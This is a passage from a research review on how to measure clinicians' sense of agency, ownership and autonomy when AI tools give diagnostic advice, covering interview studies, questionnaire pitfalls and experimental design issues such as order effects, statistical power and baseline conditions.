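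A study can count these errors if, for each case, it collects the clinician's rating of the tool's influence and her diagnoses before and after seeing the advice. Suppose the tool changes five of her 20 diagnoses, and she reports influence in three cases, two of which are among the five. She has missed three of the five changes and reported influence in one of the 15 unchanged cases. These two figures are more informative than a correlation because they distinguish clinicians who overlook influence from those who overreport it. The test is too easy if she can still see her first diagnosis when she rates the influence. Asking her later, or asking how likely she would have been to reach the final diagnosis alone, is a harder test of her self-knowledge.

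### Why a higher agency score is not always better

A lower sense-of-agency score can reflect an accurate judgment, though studies often treat a fall in the score as harm. A physician who accepts the tool's suggestion, does little checking and reports that the diagnosis was only partly hers has described the case correctly. A colleague who does the same but reports full ownership scores higher but is mistaken. A hospital that chose between tools by agency scores alone might therefore choose the one whose influence clinicians notice least. This is a realistic worry, because Wegner and Wheatley's students claimed considerable intention in the laboratory for stops that somebody else had forced.

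Influence alone does not make a feeling of ownership false, though. The physician on the ward changed her diagnosis because of the tool, but she also went back to the bedside and found signs in the patient's leg that supported the new diagnosis. She can truthfully say both that the tool influenced her and that she made the decision herself, as she could after talking to a good colleague. Her feeling of ownership would be mistaken only if it rested on a false belief, such as that she would have reached the diagnosis alone or that she had checked it properly. A study therefore has to record what clinicians checked as well as whether their answers changed.

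A physician's feeling that a diagnosis is her own may be valuable even when it is somewhat inflated. It may lead her to follow the patient up more closely, defend the decision to colleagues, and admit the mistake if the diagnosis proves wrong. If she accurately attributes the diagnosis to the tool, she may feel that the mistake is the tool's as well. Since the law and the hospital will usually hold her responsible either way, patients may be safer with a physician who feels responsible than with one who correctly identifies the source of the diagnosis.

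This argument depends on an unproven link between the feeling and the behaviour, and an inflated sense of ownership could also do harm. A physician who believes she reached a diagnosis independently may count the tool's agreement as a second opinion, even though her diagnosis came from the tool. The argument also applies more naturally to felt responsibility than to perceived influence. A clinician can know that the tool supplied the diagnosis and still consider herself fully answerable for accepting it, which gives patients the benefit of the feeling without her being mistaken about the tool's influence. For a researcher, the better outcome would be high felt responsibility and influence ratings that match the changes in the answers.

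## Using interviews to learn what clinicians mean by control

If a physician agrees with the statement "I felt fully in control", a researcher doesn't know what she means by control. She may mean that she could have refused the advice, that she examined the patient herself, or that nobody in the hospital would have objected if she had ignored the tool. An interviewer can ask her, and may learn about kinds of control that no questionnaire covers. Interviews are much weaker at showing that a tool changed anything, because samples are small and many participants talk about AI in general instead of a decision they have made.

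### Which decisions clinicians want to keep

Clinicians are clearest about what they would not hand over entirely to AI. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians, 86% of whom already used AI at work, which prescriptions an AI system could issue without their sign-off. At most 5% supported this for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was higher for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

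When an AI tool only advises, most clinicians still insist on making the final decision. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 16 of 20 participants said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision an AI tool advises. One GP dreaded becoming "a servant of an AI". Another expected to trust the tool highly and not double-check it, because checking would defeat its purpose, so this GP would still make the final decision, but only formally.

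Clinicians are happy to hand some of their work to AI. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had all used AI in clinical work or research. Half wanted AI to draw attention to important findings, and half wanted it as a second reader. Seven wanted it to compare scans over time, and seven to measure organs or lesions. The radiologists hoped this would leave them more time for difficult cases and for talking to colleagues and patients. A radiologist may therefore welcome losing control of a task such as measuring lung nodules.

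*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Atlanta and found that 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% for a critically ill one. This suggests that clinicians guard riskier decisions more closely. But in the same study, five clinicians who were taken through an imagined case of septic shock were sceptical about AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it on harder choices later. Perhaps clinicians dislike being told what they already know. Five people are too few to confirm this, but their answers are a reason to ask about particular decisions instead of "clinical decisions" as a whole.

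### Seven parts of professional autonomy

Most interview research in this area is about autonomy, which covers working conditions as well as individual decisions. In 1986 Schulz and Harrison divided physician autonomy into seven components. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) uses these components to sort the findings of earlier qualitative studies. The search found 369 papers published before November 2023, and seven met the criteria for inclusion.

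Grosser then led a second team that wrote an interview guide meant to cover all seven components. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) tried out the guide with seven physicians from two German hospitals who had all used an AI tool that helps doctors choose antibiotics for sepsis. The interviews lasted 14 to 34 minutes. The team grouped the answers into 22 subthemes, each raised in more than one interview, and judged that 11 bore directly on autonomy.

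| Component of autonomy | What might restrict it | Earlier studies that covered it (of 7) | Subthemes in the new interviews (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialty and place of work | Market or bureaucratic restrictions | 5 | 0 |
| Control over earnings | Fee schedules, salaries | 0 | 0 |
| Control over the kind and amount of work | Managers, contracts | 7 | 2 |
| Acceptance of patients | Rules on whom to accept or reject | 0 | 0 |
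| Control over diagnosis and treatment | Protocols, budgets | 7 | 7 |
| Control over the evaluation of care | Audits, peer review | 7 | 1 |
| Control over other professionals | Limits on directing other staff | 3 | 1 |

Only control over diagnosis and treatment comes close to the sense of agency, and even that component includes budgets.

The review found nearly equal amounts of hope and fear about AI. Participants in five of the seven studies worried that AI would weaken physicians' authority over clinical decisions. Some feared legal trouble if they disagreed with a recommendation, or that somebody would later use AI to search their records for errors. Six studies raised over-reliance on AI, which could leave doctors without the expertise that certain courses of action require.

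In four studies, however, participants expected AI to strengthen their control over decisions. They thought it might confirm what they already believed, make them more certain, or suggest options they had not considered. The studies reported this benefit particularly for less experienced doctors. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a junior doctor may feel surer of her decisions with a tool and also come to depend on it.

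Whether an effect counts as a gain can depend on how control is defined. One of the seven studies treated help with following guidelines as a benefit, but Grosser and colleagues point out that, by Schulz and Harrison's account, following guidelines strictly may reduce a physician's control over diagnosis and treatment.

The review's largest weakness is the limited set of studies available to it. Only one, Lombi and Rossero (2024), *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, recruited people specifically for their experience with medical AI, and it was also the only one to focus explicitly on physician autonomy. The others mostly showed participants descriptions or videos of possible systems. The review is therefore poor evidence of how medical AI affects doctors in practice, though it covers their hopes and fears well.

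### Questions that missed their target

The new German interviews should have been more informative, because every participant had used a real tool. Most of the seven physicians did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy, and one was firm that this was not a worry. All agreed that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers. Some nevertheless expected doctors to lose skills or stop thinking for themselves, or thought that savings from AI could put doctors under pressure to cut costs. One said that a contrary opinion from the AI "would make me feel uncertain", while another said it would not lead to any self-doubt.

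These answers are still mostly predictions. Of the 11 subthemes on autonomy, four are recommendations, for example that physicians should keep the final decision. The quotations about possible harms are all hypothetical, with phrases such as "I could imagine". The finding that most participants had no strong fear of losing autonomy is therefore a forecast by seven people, six of them men, and doesn't show that the antibiotic tool left their sense of agency intact.

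The other 11 subthemes had little or nothing to do with autonomy. Seven were about what AI can do, for example whether it can decide which patients to treat first. Two were about careers and two about income. The team wanted to know whether AI might limit physicians' ability to choose where they work, but the physicians explained whether they would *like* to work in a hospital that used AI. The question about income was meant to be about their control over it, but they predicted how AI would affect their pay. They also switched between discussing the antibiotic tool and systems they imagined.

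Grosser and colleagues advise interviewers to explain each component of autonomy, make clear that they are asking about autonomy and not the benefits of AI, and specify which system they mean. They also raise the possibility that physicians may not regard earnings or choice of workplace as part of their autonomy at all. If so, a better explanation would produce answers about earnings without revealing what physicians themselves mean by autonomy.

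For a study of diagnostic advice, the safest course is to avoid both "autonomy" and "agency" and ask about a case the clinician remembers.

| Question that may misfire | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI threaten your autonomy? | It invites a forecast and leaves "autonomy" undefined | Think of your last case with this tool. Did it make anything easier or harder for you to decide? |
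| Should the doctor have the final say? | Nearly everyone says yes | When did you last overrule this tool, and what happened next? |
| Is the tool good at diagnosis? | It measures the tool's reputation | What did you check before you accepted or rejected its suggestion? |
| Did you feel in control? | It does not say of what | Which parts of this diagnosis did you work out yourself? |

### What clinicians describe after using a tool

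Of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, 15 brought up human agency and oversight. They wanted to keep control of the diagnostic process and the authority to make the final decision. The interview guide listed human oversight as an ethical topic, so the questions may partly explain the high count. More importantly, the view that the radiologist must decide is a norm, and a radiologist can sincerely hold it yet still feel, when she is busy, that she is just approving the computer's answers.

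Chupetlovska and colleagues recognise this gap, noting that heavy workloads make AI attractive but also make careful oversight harder. Seven of the radiologists worried about over-reliance, though they usually described it as a future problem. One thought AI would make them more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes. Nine said they would take full responsibility for errors involving AI, four would hold developers responsible, and four were unsure. These answers are useful evidence about accountability, but they don't show whether radiologists feel that a particular diagnosis is their own.

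Researchers understand clinicians' experience better when they watch them work. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch followed radiologists and radiographers (the staff who take the images) at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023. They observed 20 working sessions of two to three hours each and held 24 interviews with 14 people.

At one hospital, an AI system had replaced the first of two readers for low-risk breast-screening images. One radiologist noticed being more likely to recall a woman for further tests when the system gave a middling risk score, even without seeing anything on the images to justify it. The radiologist had also begun to zoom in on the areas the system had marked, checking them for errors, instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. Questionnaires can easily miss this kind of influence. In response to two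 of Fregosi and colleagues' items, this radiologist could truthfully report feeling free to choose and fully in control, because the system had mainly affected where to look. An item such as "The tool determined which findings I examined most closely" would fit the radiologist's account better.

At the other hospital, an AI system graded arthritis in knee X-rays and radiographers told patients the result. A manager said that the radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what to do next, but do not assess the images. They could truthfully report on a questionnaire that the decision was theirs, even though the diagnosis came from the system. One radiographer began checking the X-rays too, although this was not part of the job, and enjoyed learning to spot errors.

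The same manager had once overruled the system, after a senior radiologist agreed that its reading was wrong. The manager later regretted this because it had put at risk a project meant to save resources. An interviewer who asks only whether clinicians are allowed to overrule a tool will not learn that doing so can have consequences they regret.

Galsgaard and Buch use "agency" for the capacity to affect what happens in a practice, so their findings apply only indirectly to the *feeling* of agency. *Professional Expertise Practice Adaptation and Sense of Agency During AI Implementation* (2025) deals with the feeling more directly. It also draws on observation at two Danish hospitals, and examines the tension between how radiology staff were meant to use their expertise alongside AI and how they experienced it. The challenges included disruption, having to re-validate results, constant vigilance,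 and rejection of the system. Staff coped by moving between several ways of combining their expertise with the AI's, which rebuilt their sense of agency. If that is typical, staff would report a weaker sense of agency on a questionnaire in the first week than on one six months later. Observation of this kind cannot measure the size of the loss or the recovery.

Clinicians can also find an AI tool reassuring from the start. Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026), in *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, interviewed ten Norwegian physiotherapists who had used an AI tool with their own patients. The tool showed the three most similar earlier patients who had recovered well and the treatment they had received. The physiotherapists mostly felt that it confirmed their own plans, and some used it to show patients that the plan was sound, which increased their authority,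 at least in front of the patient. But many saw no need to share the treatment screen, and only two of the 11 patients interviewed had looked at it with their physiotherapist. A tool that agrees with the clinician is an easy test of agency, and these interviews provide less evidence about what happens when it disagrees.

All of these accounts depend partly on memory, and people often misremember what influenced them. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking clinicians to think aloud while they decide. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians do this as they worked through complex sepsis cases with several AI interfaces. The researchers could then connect specific pieces of AI information with their effects, such as considering an alternative or resolving a contradiction. If a physician on the ward said "the tool has embolism first, so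 I'd better look at that leg again", she would have reported the influence before she had time to revise her account of it. Thinking aloud may make clinicians reason more carefully than usual, so researchers should not treat it as a record of normal practice.

### Threat to professional identity

Some of what clinicians describe as a loss of control is worry about their profession. *Professional identity threat* is the sense that a technology endangers a person's expertise, status or role. Lombi and Rossero interviewed 12 Italian radiologists whose departments were testing or using AI. The radiologists generally did not think that AI reduced their freedom to decide, but they did see it as a threat to their authority as experts in reading images. In response, they emphasised the parts of their expertise that go beyond reading images, or presented skill with AI as a way to set themselves apart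 from other doctors.

How clinicians see AI's effect on their control also depends on their role. Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) studied radiology professionals in England's National Health Service in *The AI of the Beholder*. Front-line staff saw AI as intruding on their territory and threatening their control of tasks, while people in some other roles thought it would complement or even extend what they could do. Averaging responses across a department could hide both reactions.

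A radiologist may feel that every diagnosis today was hers and still fear that nobody will need radiologists in 20 years. Conversely, a student who copies the tool's answer may feel little ownership of it but not feel threatened by the tool, because she has no established role to lose.

The main experiment on identity threat partly mixes the two. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans (2025) gave 292 people, 278 of them medical students, a written scenario about a fictitious tool that predicts sepsis. The scenario randomly varied whether the tool explained its risk score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether it required the user's signature. Participants then rated their trust and sense of threat on five-point scales.

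Threat was low overall, averaging 1.9, and was higher when the tool required a signature. The increase was 0.34 points in the published regression, but that model includes interactions between features, so the figure probably applies only to tools that give no explanation. The simple correlation of 0.12 implies a small average difference of about 0.17 points.

Explanations clearly increased trust, by about half a point. Ackerhans also concludes that explanations directly increase feelings of threat but indirectly reduce them by raising trust. The evidence for a direct increase is thin, because the effect was statistically significant in one model (0.35) but not in a simpler one (0.14). Overall, people who saw an explanation felt no more threatened than those who did not. Detailed treatment advice raised trust and had no clear effect on threat.

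The threat scale includes the statement that using the tool "reduces my control over clinical decisions", which is about agency. A signature might raise the score because participants felt less in control or because they felt that management was watching them, and the average doesn't show which. Participants made no decisions with the tool in the experiment, so they could only imagine losing control. To measure both agency and threat, a study should score such a statement with the other agency items and ask about status and expertise separately. Asking the status and expertise questions once per participant is probably enough, because a clinician's view of her profession is unlikely to change from one patient to the next.

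## Designing an experiment that can show a change in agency

Interviews can reveal what clinicians mean by control, but testing whether a tool changes it requires an experiment. Fregosi and colleagues wrote their 22-item scale for such an experiment. Their experiment is worth examining in detail because its weaknesses are common and most have a known remedy.

### Ten cases in two formats

Each participant diagnoses ten cases that a clinician adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case includes the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. The participant looks at the tool's output, chooses between two diagnoses, and rates their confidence, the tool's usefulness and the complexity of the case.

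For the first five cases, the tool recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, which use the judicial format, the participant reads persuasive arguments for the correct diagnosis and for its most plausible rival. If the man with the swollen ankles were one of the cases, the single recommendation might be pulmonary embolism, supported by his recent operation. In the judicial format, the participant would also read an argument for heart failure, supported by his history of heart trouble. One system presents both arguments in the *alternative* version, while two systems present one each in the *antagonist* version. Each participant is randomly assigned to one version.

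The researchers simulate the tool, so all participants see the same advice. They set the single recommendations to be right 80% of the time. Participants complete the agency scale after the fifth case and again after the tenth, then answer questionnaires on personality and decision style. Fregosi planned to recruit at least 50 medical students and clinicians from the University of Milan, and set out five hypotheses.

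| Hypothesis | Prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Sense of agency and felt responsibility are higher with the judicial format | Each participant with herself |
| H2 | Accuracy is higher with the single recommendation, but confidence may be higher with the judicial format | Each participant with herself |
| H3 | Accuracy and confidence differ between the one-system and two-system versions | Two groups |
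| H4 | Perceived influence is lower with the judicial format, and perceived usefulness is equal or higher | Each participant with herself |
| H5 | Usefulness, influence, agency and responsibility differ between the one-system and two-system versions | Two groups |

H1 assumes that an active choice preserves agency, but it could plausibly reduce agency instead. The clinician still chooses from options the tool generated, and choosing between two persuasive arguments is hard. In the hidden-arrow experiments that Chambon and colleagues reviewed, people felt more in control when an action was easy to select.

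For H3 and H5, Fregosi expects clinicians to treat two disagreeing systems much like two disagreeing experts, whereas a single system that contradicts itself may look incoherent. Neither hypothesis firmly predicts a direction, so a difference in either direction would count as support.

Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025, and as of December 2026 they do not appear to have published any results on H1. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier X-ray study of the judicial format, reported accuracy, confidence and usefulness but no agency ratings. The group also seems not to have settled how to measure agency. *Human Agency and Skill in AI-Supported Work* (Fregosi, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a workshop where participants would identify evaluation measures, among other things.

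### No unaided cases

Every case in the study comes with advice, so the results can show which format leaves clinicians with a stronger sense of agency, but not whether either format lowers it. If ownership averaged 3.0 after the single recommendations and 3.3 after the judicial cases, both averages could still be above or below the average for cases without advice, which the study doesn't measure.

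| Ownership if the same clinicians had worked unaided | What the tool did |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | Both formats weakened ownership, the judicial format by half as much |
| 3.3 | The single recommendation weakened ownership, and the judicial format left it unchanged |
| 3.0 | The judicial format strengthened ownership, and the single recommendation left it unchanged |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool at all needs to know which row is true. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint on simulated driving, has a suitable baseline, a condition in which participants controlled the car themselves. In the other condition they had AI assistance. The researchers measured both felt control and intentional binding.

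Adding unaided cases to the diagnostic study would mean rewriting the questionnaire. Of the 22 statements, 18 mention the system, so a clinician who had worked alone could answer only four of them as written. Statements such as "this diagnosis was entirely my own" work with or without a tool. If unaided ratings were already near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), almost any tool would look harmful. Letting unaided clinicians use the reference works they would normally consult helps, because the tool is then compared with ordinary practice instead of with working from memory alone.

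### A fixed order

All participants see the single recommendations first. By the sixth case, they know the task better, may be tired, and may be more guarded after completing the agency scale. Agency scores could therefore rise as H1 predicts even if the format had no effect.

The cases also come in a fixed order, so the same five always go with the single recommendation. If the last five are easier to recognise, clinicians may feel more ownership of them whatever the format.

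Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of order and suggest that future studies balance the order or allow for each case's position in the analysis. Allowing for position might work for confidence, which participants rate ten times, because a gradual trend looks different from a jump at the sixth case. It can't work for agency, because each participant gives only one set of agency scores for each format, so no statistical model can separate the effect of format from the effect of position.

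Balancing does solve this problem. Half of the participants start with the judicial format and half with the single recommendation. If practice changes the scores by the same amount in both halves, then

*judicial score − single-recommendation score, judicial second = effect of format + effect of practice*

*judicial score − single-recommendation score, judicial first = effect of format − effect of practice*

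and the average of the two differences is the effect of the format. If the differences are 0.30 and 0.10, the format accounts for 0.20 and practice for 0.10.

This correction does not remove carry-over that differs between the two orders. Clinicians who have just weighed rival arguments may imagine a rival to each recommendation when they later see recommendations singly, while those who start with single recommendations may carry nothing into the judicial cases. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the first blocks, which carry-over cannot affect, but this compares separate groups and needs many more people.

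An earlier plan from the same team avoided both problems. *A Frictional Design Approach* (Fregosi and Cabitza, 2024) proposed an experiment in which people classify 30 sentences as hate speech or not. Participants would be randomly assigned to a single format, answer before and after seeing the tool's output, and rate their agency once, at the end. The argument for hate speech would appear on the left of the screen for half of the judicial group and on the right for the other half. The diagnostic plan does not mention this precaution, although clinicians may give more weight to whichever argument they read first.

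Researchers can test whether details such as the layout of a rating scale affect the results. In one experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people used sliders to rate responsibility, and the researchers varied whether "You" was on the left or the right. The position made no significant difference to the ratings (*p* = 0.72) or to the effect under study (*p* = 0.61).

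### Formats that differ in more than format

In the judicial cases, one of the two arguments always supports the correct diagnosis, whereas the single recommendation is correct in only four cases out of five. But a participant who knew no medicine could score 80% by following the recommendations. Choosing between two equally persuasive arguments, she would score about 50%, because every case has two possible answers. The higher accuracy that H2 predicts for single recommendations is therefore partly built into the materials.

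The imbalance also affects the agency ratings. A clinician may report less influence in the judicial format because she exercised her own judgement, as Fregosi proposes, or simply because she received no recommendation, just as she would report less influence from a blank screen.

Differences in accuracy could also affect agency ratings if clinicians sense how well they are doing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment with radiologists that compared several ways for a language model to present its answer. Accuracy was 9.7% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a differential-diagnosis format. A clinician who struggles with a format may feel that her answers are not her own because she suspects they are wrong, rather than because the tool reduced her control over them.

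Both formats should contain the same material, to isolate the effect of having to judge. Every participant could read the same two arguments, with the tool naming its preferred diagnosis to only half of the participants. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this design in an experiment with 450 participants on reporting illegal social-media posts. One group worked without help, one saw a suggested legal provision with a short rationale, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions. All three groups chose from the same list of provisions. Each person in the two groups with help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on another, in balanced order. The researchers measured accuracy, the quality of people's explanations, time and trust, but not agency.

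Offering clinicians only two answers also limits what a study can show about ownership. Thinking of a diagnosis is part of what makes it one's own, and participants in the diagnostic study never get to do this. They would need to type a diagnosis before seeing any options for the study to capture that part of ownership.

### What 50 participants can detect

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The smallest difference they can then expect to detect, in standard deviations, is roughly

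*each participant compared with herself: 2.8 ÷ √(number of participants)*

*two separate groups: 2.8 × √(2 ÷ number in each group)*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. If 50 participants see both formats, the study can detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between them. The one-system and two-system versions have only 25 participants each, so a difference between those versions has to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be detected. Comparing each participant's own responses is more sensitive because lasting differences between participants, such as a habit of choosing "strongly agree", cancel out.

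Suppose participants' ownership averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and so do the changes in their averages from one format to the other. The study could then detect a change of 0.2 points between formats, or one step on one or two of the seven ownership statements. It could detect a difference between the two judicial versions only if they differed by at least 0.4 points, or one step on nearly three statements. Attributing the same arguments to two systems instead of one is unlikely to make that much difference. A fair test of H5 would need about 100 participants in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

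The same limit applies to the plans to study experience and personality. Even with equal numbers of students and clinicians, the study could detect a difference in how the format affects the two groups only if that difference were at least about 0.8 standard deviations. It could detect a correlation between a personality trait and the change in agency only if the correlation were at least about 0.39.

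The five hypotheses also involve 12 comparisons, before splitting clinicians by experience. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 12 keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the smallest detectable difference between formats from 0.40 to about 0.52 standard deviations. It is better to name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

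Finding no significant difference would not show that the formats are equivalent. With 50 participants and an average change of 0.1 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.38, a range that includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter.

### Many ratings from few people

Asking about agency after every case looks like a cheap way to get more data. Fifty participants who rate five cases in each format provide 500 ratings. But one clinician's ratings resemble each other, because one physician feels responsible for everything and another finds every tool intrusive. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from such lasting differences between people. When a researcher estimates a group's average,

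*effective number of ratings = (people × cases) ÷ (1 + (cases − 1) × intraclass correlation)*

The table shows the result for an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

| People | Cases each | Ratings | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 114 |
| 8 | 75 | 600 | 26 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues' prostate-scan experiment had eight people with 75 cases each. More scans would hardly have helped. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, eight people can never provide more than the equivalent of about 27 independent ratings (8 ÷ 0.3). In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five junior specialists diagnosed before seeing the AI's suggestions. With the same correlation, a researcher who treated 1,000 agency ratings from five people as independent would report a margin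 of error almost eight times too small.

The penalty is smaller when each person works in every condition, because lasting differences between people cancel out. But people also differ in how strongly a tool affects them, and testing each person on more cases cannot make up for having too few people to average out that variation.

The cases themselves are a sample too. An easy case probably produces high ownership ratings from everyone, so a result based on five cases per format may not hold for five others. The usual solution is a *mixed-effects model*, which treats each rating as a sum:

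*rating = overall average + effect of the format + this person's tendency + this case's tendency + this person's own response to the format + random error*

The model's margin of error for the format depends on the number of people and cases, not just the number of ratings.

### When the scenario supplies the answer

Careful statistics cannot rescue a study whose questions repeat what participants have just read. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, provide a clear example and are frank about it. They gave 300 adults one of three descriptions of a legal decision that turned out badly:

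- *low AI*: the AI searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation;
- *moderate AI*: the AI made a recommendation, which the reviewer could check against the evidence and revise or reject;
- *high AI*: the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

Participants then rated the reviewer on seven-point scales.

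| Average rating of the reviewer | Low AI | Moderate AI | High AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Control over the decision | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Responsibility for the outcome | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |

The effects are very large. The scenario accounts for 54% of the variation in ownership ratings and 50% in control ratings. But the ratings are circular as evidence that AI involvement reduces agency. The control items were about whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work, and the scenarios had already given that information. A participant who read that the reviewer only looked for procedural errors, and then gave a low rating for control, may just have shown that she understood the text. The ownership items, on whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement, have the same problem.

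Circular items also make two concepts look more alike than they are. Ownership and control correlated at 0.81 across the whole sample, partly because the scenarios raised or lowered both ratings together. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 among people who read the same scenario.

Liu and Li also explored whether lower ownership leads to lower control or the reverse, but could not tell from their data. For moderate compared with low AI, the part of the drop in responsibility mediated by control alone was 0.15 points when they assumed that ownership came first and 0.34 when they assumed that control did. Both models explained 54% of the variation in responsibility.

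The participants judged a fictional reviewer and made no decisions themselves, so the study measured how observers assign responsibility, not anyone's sense of agency. The scenarios also changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene together, so the results cannot show which change mattered.

The instructions in a diagnostic experiment can suggest to clinicians how they should rate their sense of agency. If the judicial format opens with "you are the judge" and the questionnaire asks whether the clinician felt in control, a high score may only reflect that wording. An easy check is to describe the formats to other clinicians, who diagnose nothing, and ask them to predict the ratings. If their predictions are accurate, the ratings may reflect what people expect of each format more than what it was like to use. Instructions should therefore explain how to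 use the tool without hinting at its intended effect on the clinician.

### A design that could answer the question

A researcher could test whether advice changes clinicians' sense of agency, and whether its timing matters, by giving each clinician 12 cases in three blocks of four: one block unaided, one in the human-first order and one in the AI-first order.

Everett and colleagues recruited 70 clinicians for a trial comparing AI advice given before and after the clinician's own assessment, so a comparison of this size is feasible. The AI also wrote a synthesis of its assessment and the clinician's, with comments on where they disagreed. An agency experiment should leave out the synthesis and give identical advice in both orders, so that the content doesn't change along with the timing.

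To balance the design, the three blocks should run in all six possible orders across clinicians. Three sets of cases should rotate through the three conditions, so that each case appears equally often in each condition. One of the four recommendations in each aided block is wrong, and its position among the four cases should rotate as well. This gives 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 versions of the experiment, one for each of 72 clinicians. With 72 clinicians, the experiment can detect a within-person difference of about 0.33 standard deviations.

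Clinicians who have just completed the human-first block may still carry over the habit of forming their own diagnosis before they look at the advice, which would make the AI-first block less different from the human-first block. If a pilot suggests that this happens, each clinician should work in only one condition. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two conditions would then require about 300 clinicians in total.

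*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, randomly assigned physicians to receive error-free advice or advice that contained errors. Randomizing which recommendations are wrong lets a researcher fairly compare agency after good advice with agency after bad advice. A comparison between followed and rejected advice would not be fair, because clinicians choose which advice to follow, and they probably reject it when they already feel sure. Participants should learn the correct diagnoses only after the last rating.

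After each case, clinicians rate three short statements, one each on control, ownership and felt responsibility, worded to make sense with or without the tool. After a random third of the aided cases, they also rate how much the tool changed their view.

The behavioural measure depends on the condition. For human-first cases, the researcher calculates the switch rate and uses the counts from Campagner and colleagues to separate useful changes from harmful ones. For AI-first cases, the researcher compares the answers with unaided answers to the same cases, so the unaided block is the baseline for behaviour as well as feelings.

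| Ownership ratings | Diagnoses | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower in both aided blocks than in the unaided block | Changed in both | The advice weakened ownership as well as changing answers |
| Lower in the AI-first block only | Changed about equally in both | Recording a diagnosis first protects ownership without reducing the tool's influence |
| The same in all three blocks | Changed in both | The tool influenced answers without making clinicians feel less ownership |
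| Lower in both aided blocks | Hardly changed | The presence of advice weakens ownership even when it has little effect on answers |

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should publish a dated analysis plan that names the main outcome, the main comparison, the statistical model and the smallest difference that would matter. If the main outcome is ownership and the main comparison is between the AI-first and unaided conditions, a surprising result for responsibility is something to test in the next study. The smallest difference that would matter is needed to interpret a null result. With 72 clinicians, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the average change, so an average very close to zero would rule out a change of 0.3 standard deviations.

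The plan should also state who will be excluded and why, and the researcher should log every exclusion with the person's condition. Liu and Li screened 318 people and kept 300, but their surviving records do not show whether the other 18 had already read a scenario. If more people drop out of one condition than another, the groups may no longer be comparable, even with random assignment. Running the whole analysis on invented data beforehand is a good way to find gaps in the plan.

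## Experiments with clinicians and what they found

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment like the one just described. Researchers have varied how a tool presents its advice, what they told physicians about responsibility, and how much of the work the tool did. Any of these changes could make a diagnosis feel more or less like the clinician's own, but the researchers seldom asked whether they did. Fregosi and colleagues note that studies in this area usually measure trust, reliance or satisfaction as proxies for agency. They have not yet published results from their own study of the judicial format.

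### Two opposed explanations and no recommendation

The main clinical test of the judicial format so far is the X-ray study that Cabitza and colleagues published in 2025. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists each read 18 spinal X-rays, chosen for their difficulty, and recorded whether they saw a fracture and how confident they were. They then saw two *activation maps*, overlays that highlight parts of an image. One map supported a diagnosis of fracture and the other supported a diagnosis of no fracture. The tool did not indicate which was right, and the clinicians could revise both their diagnosis and their confidence.

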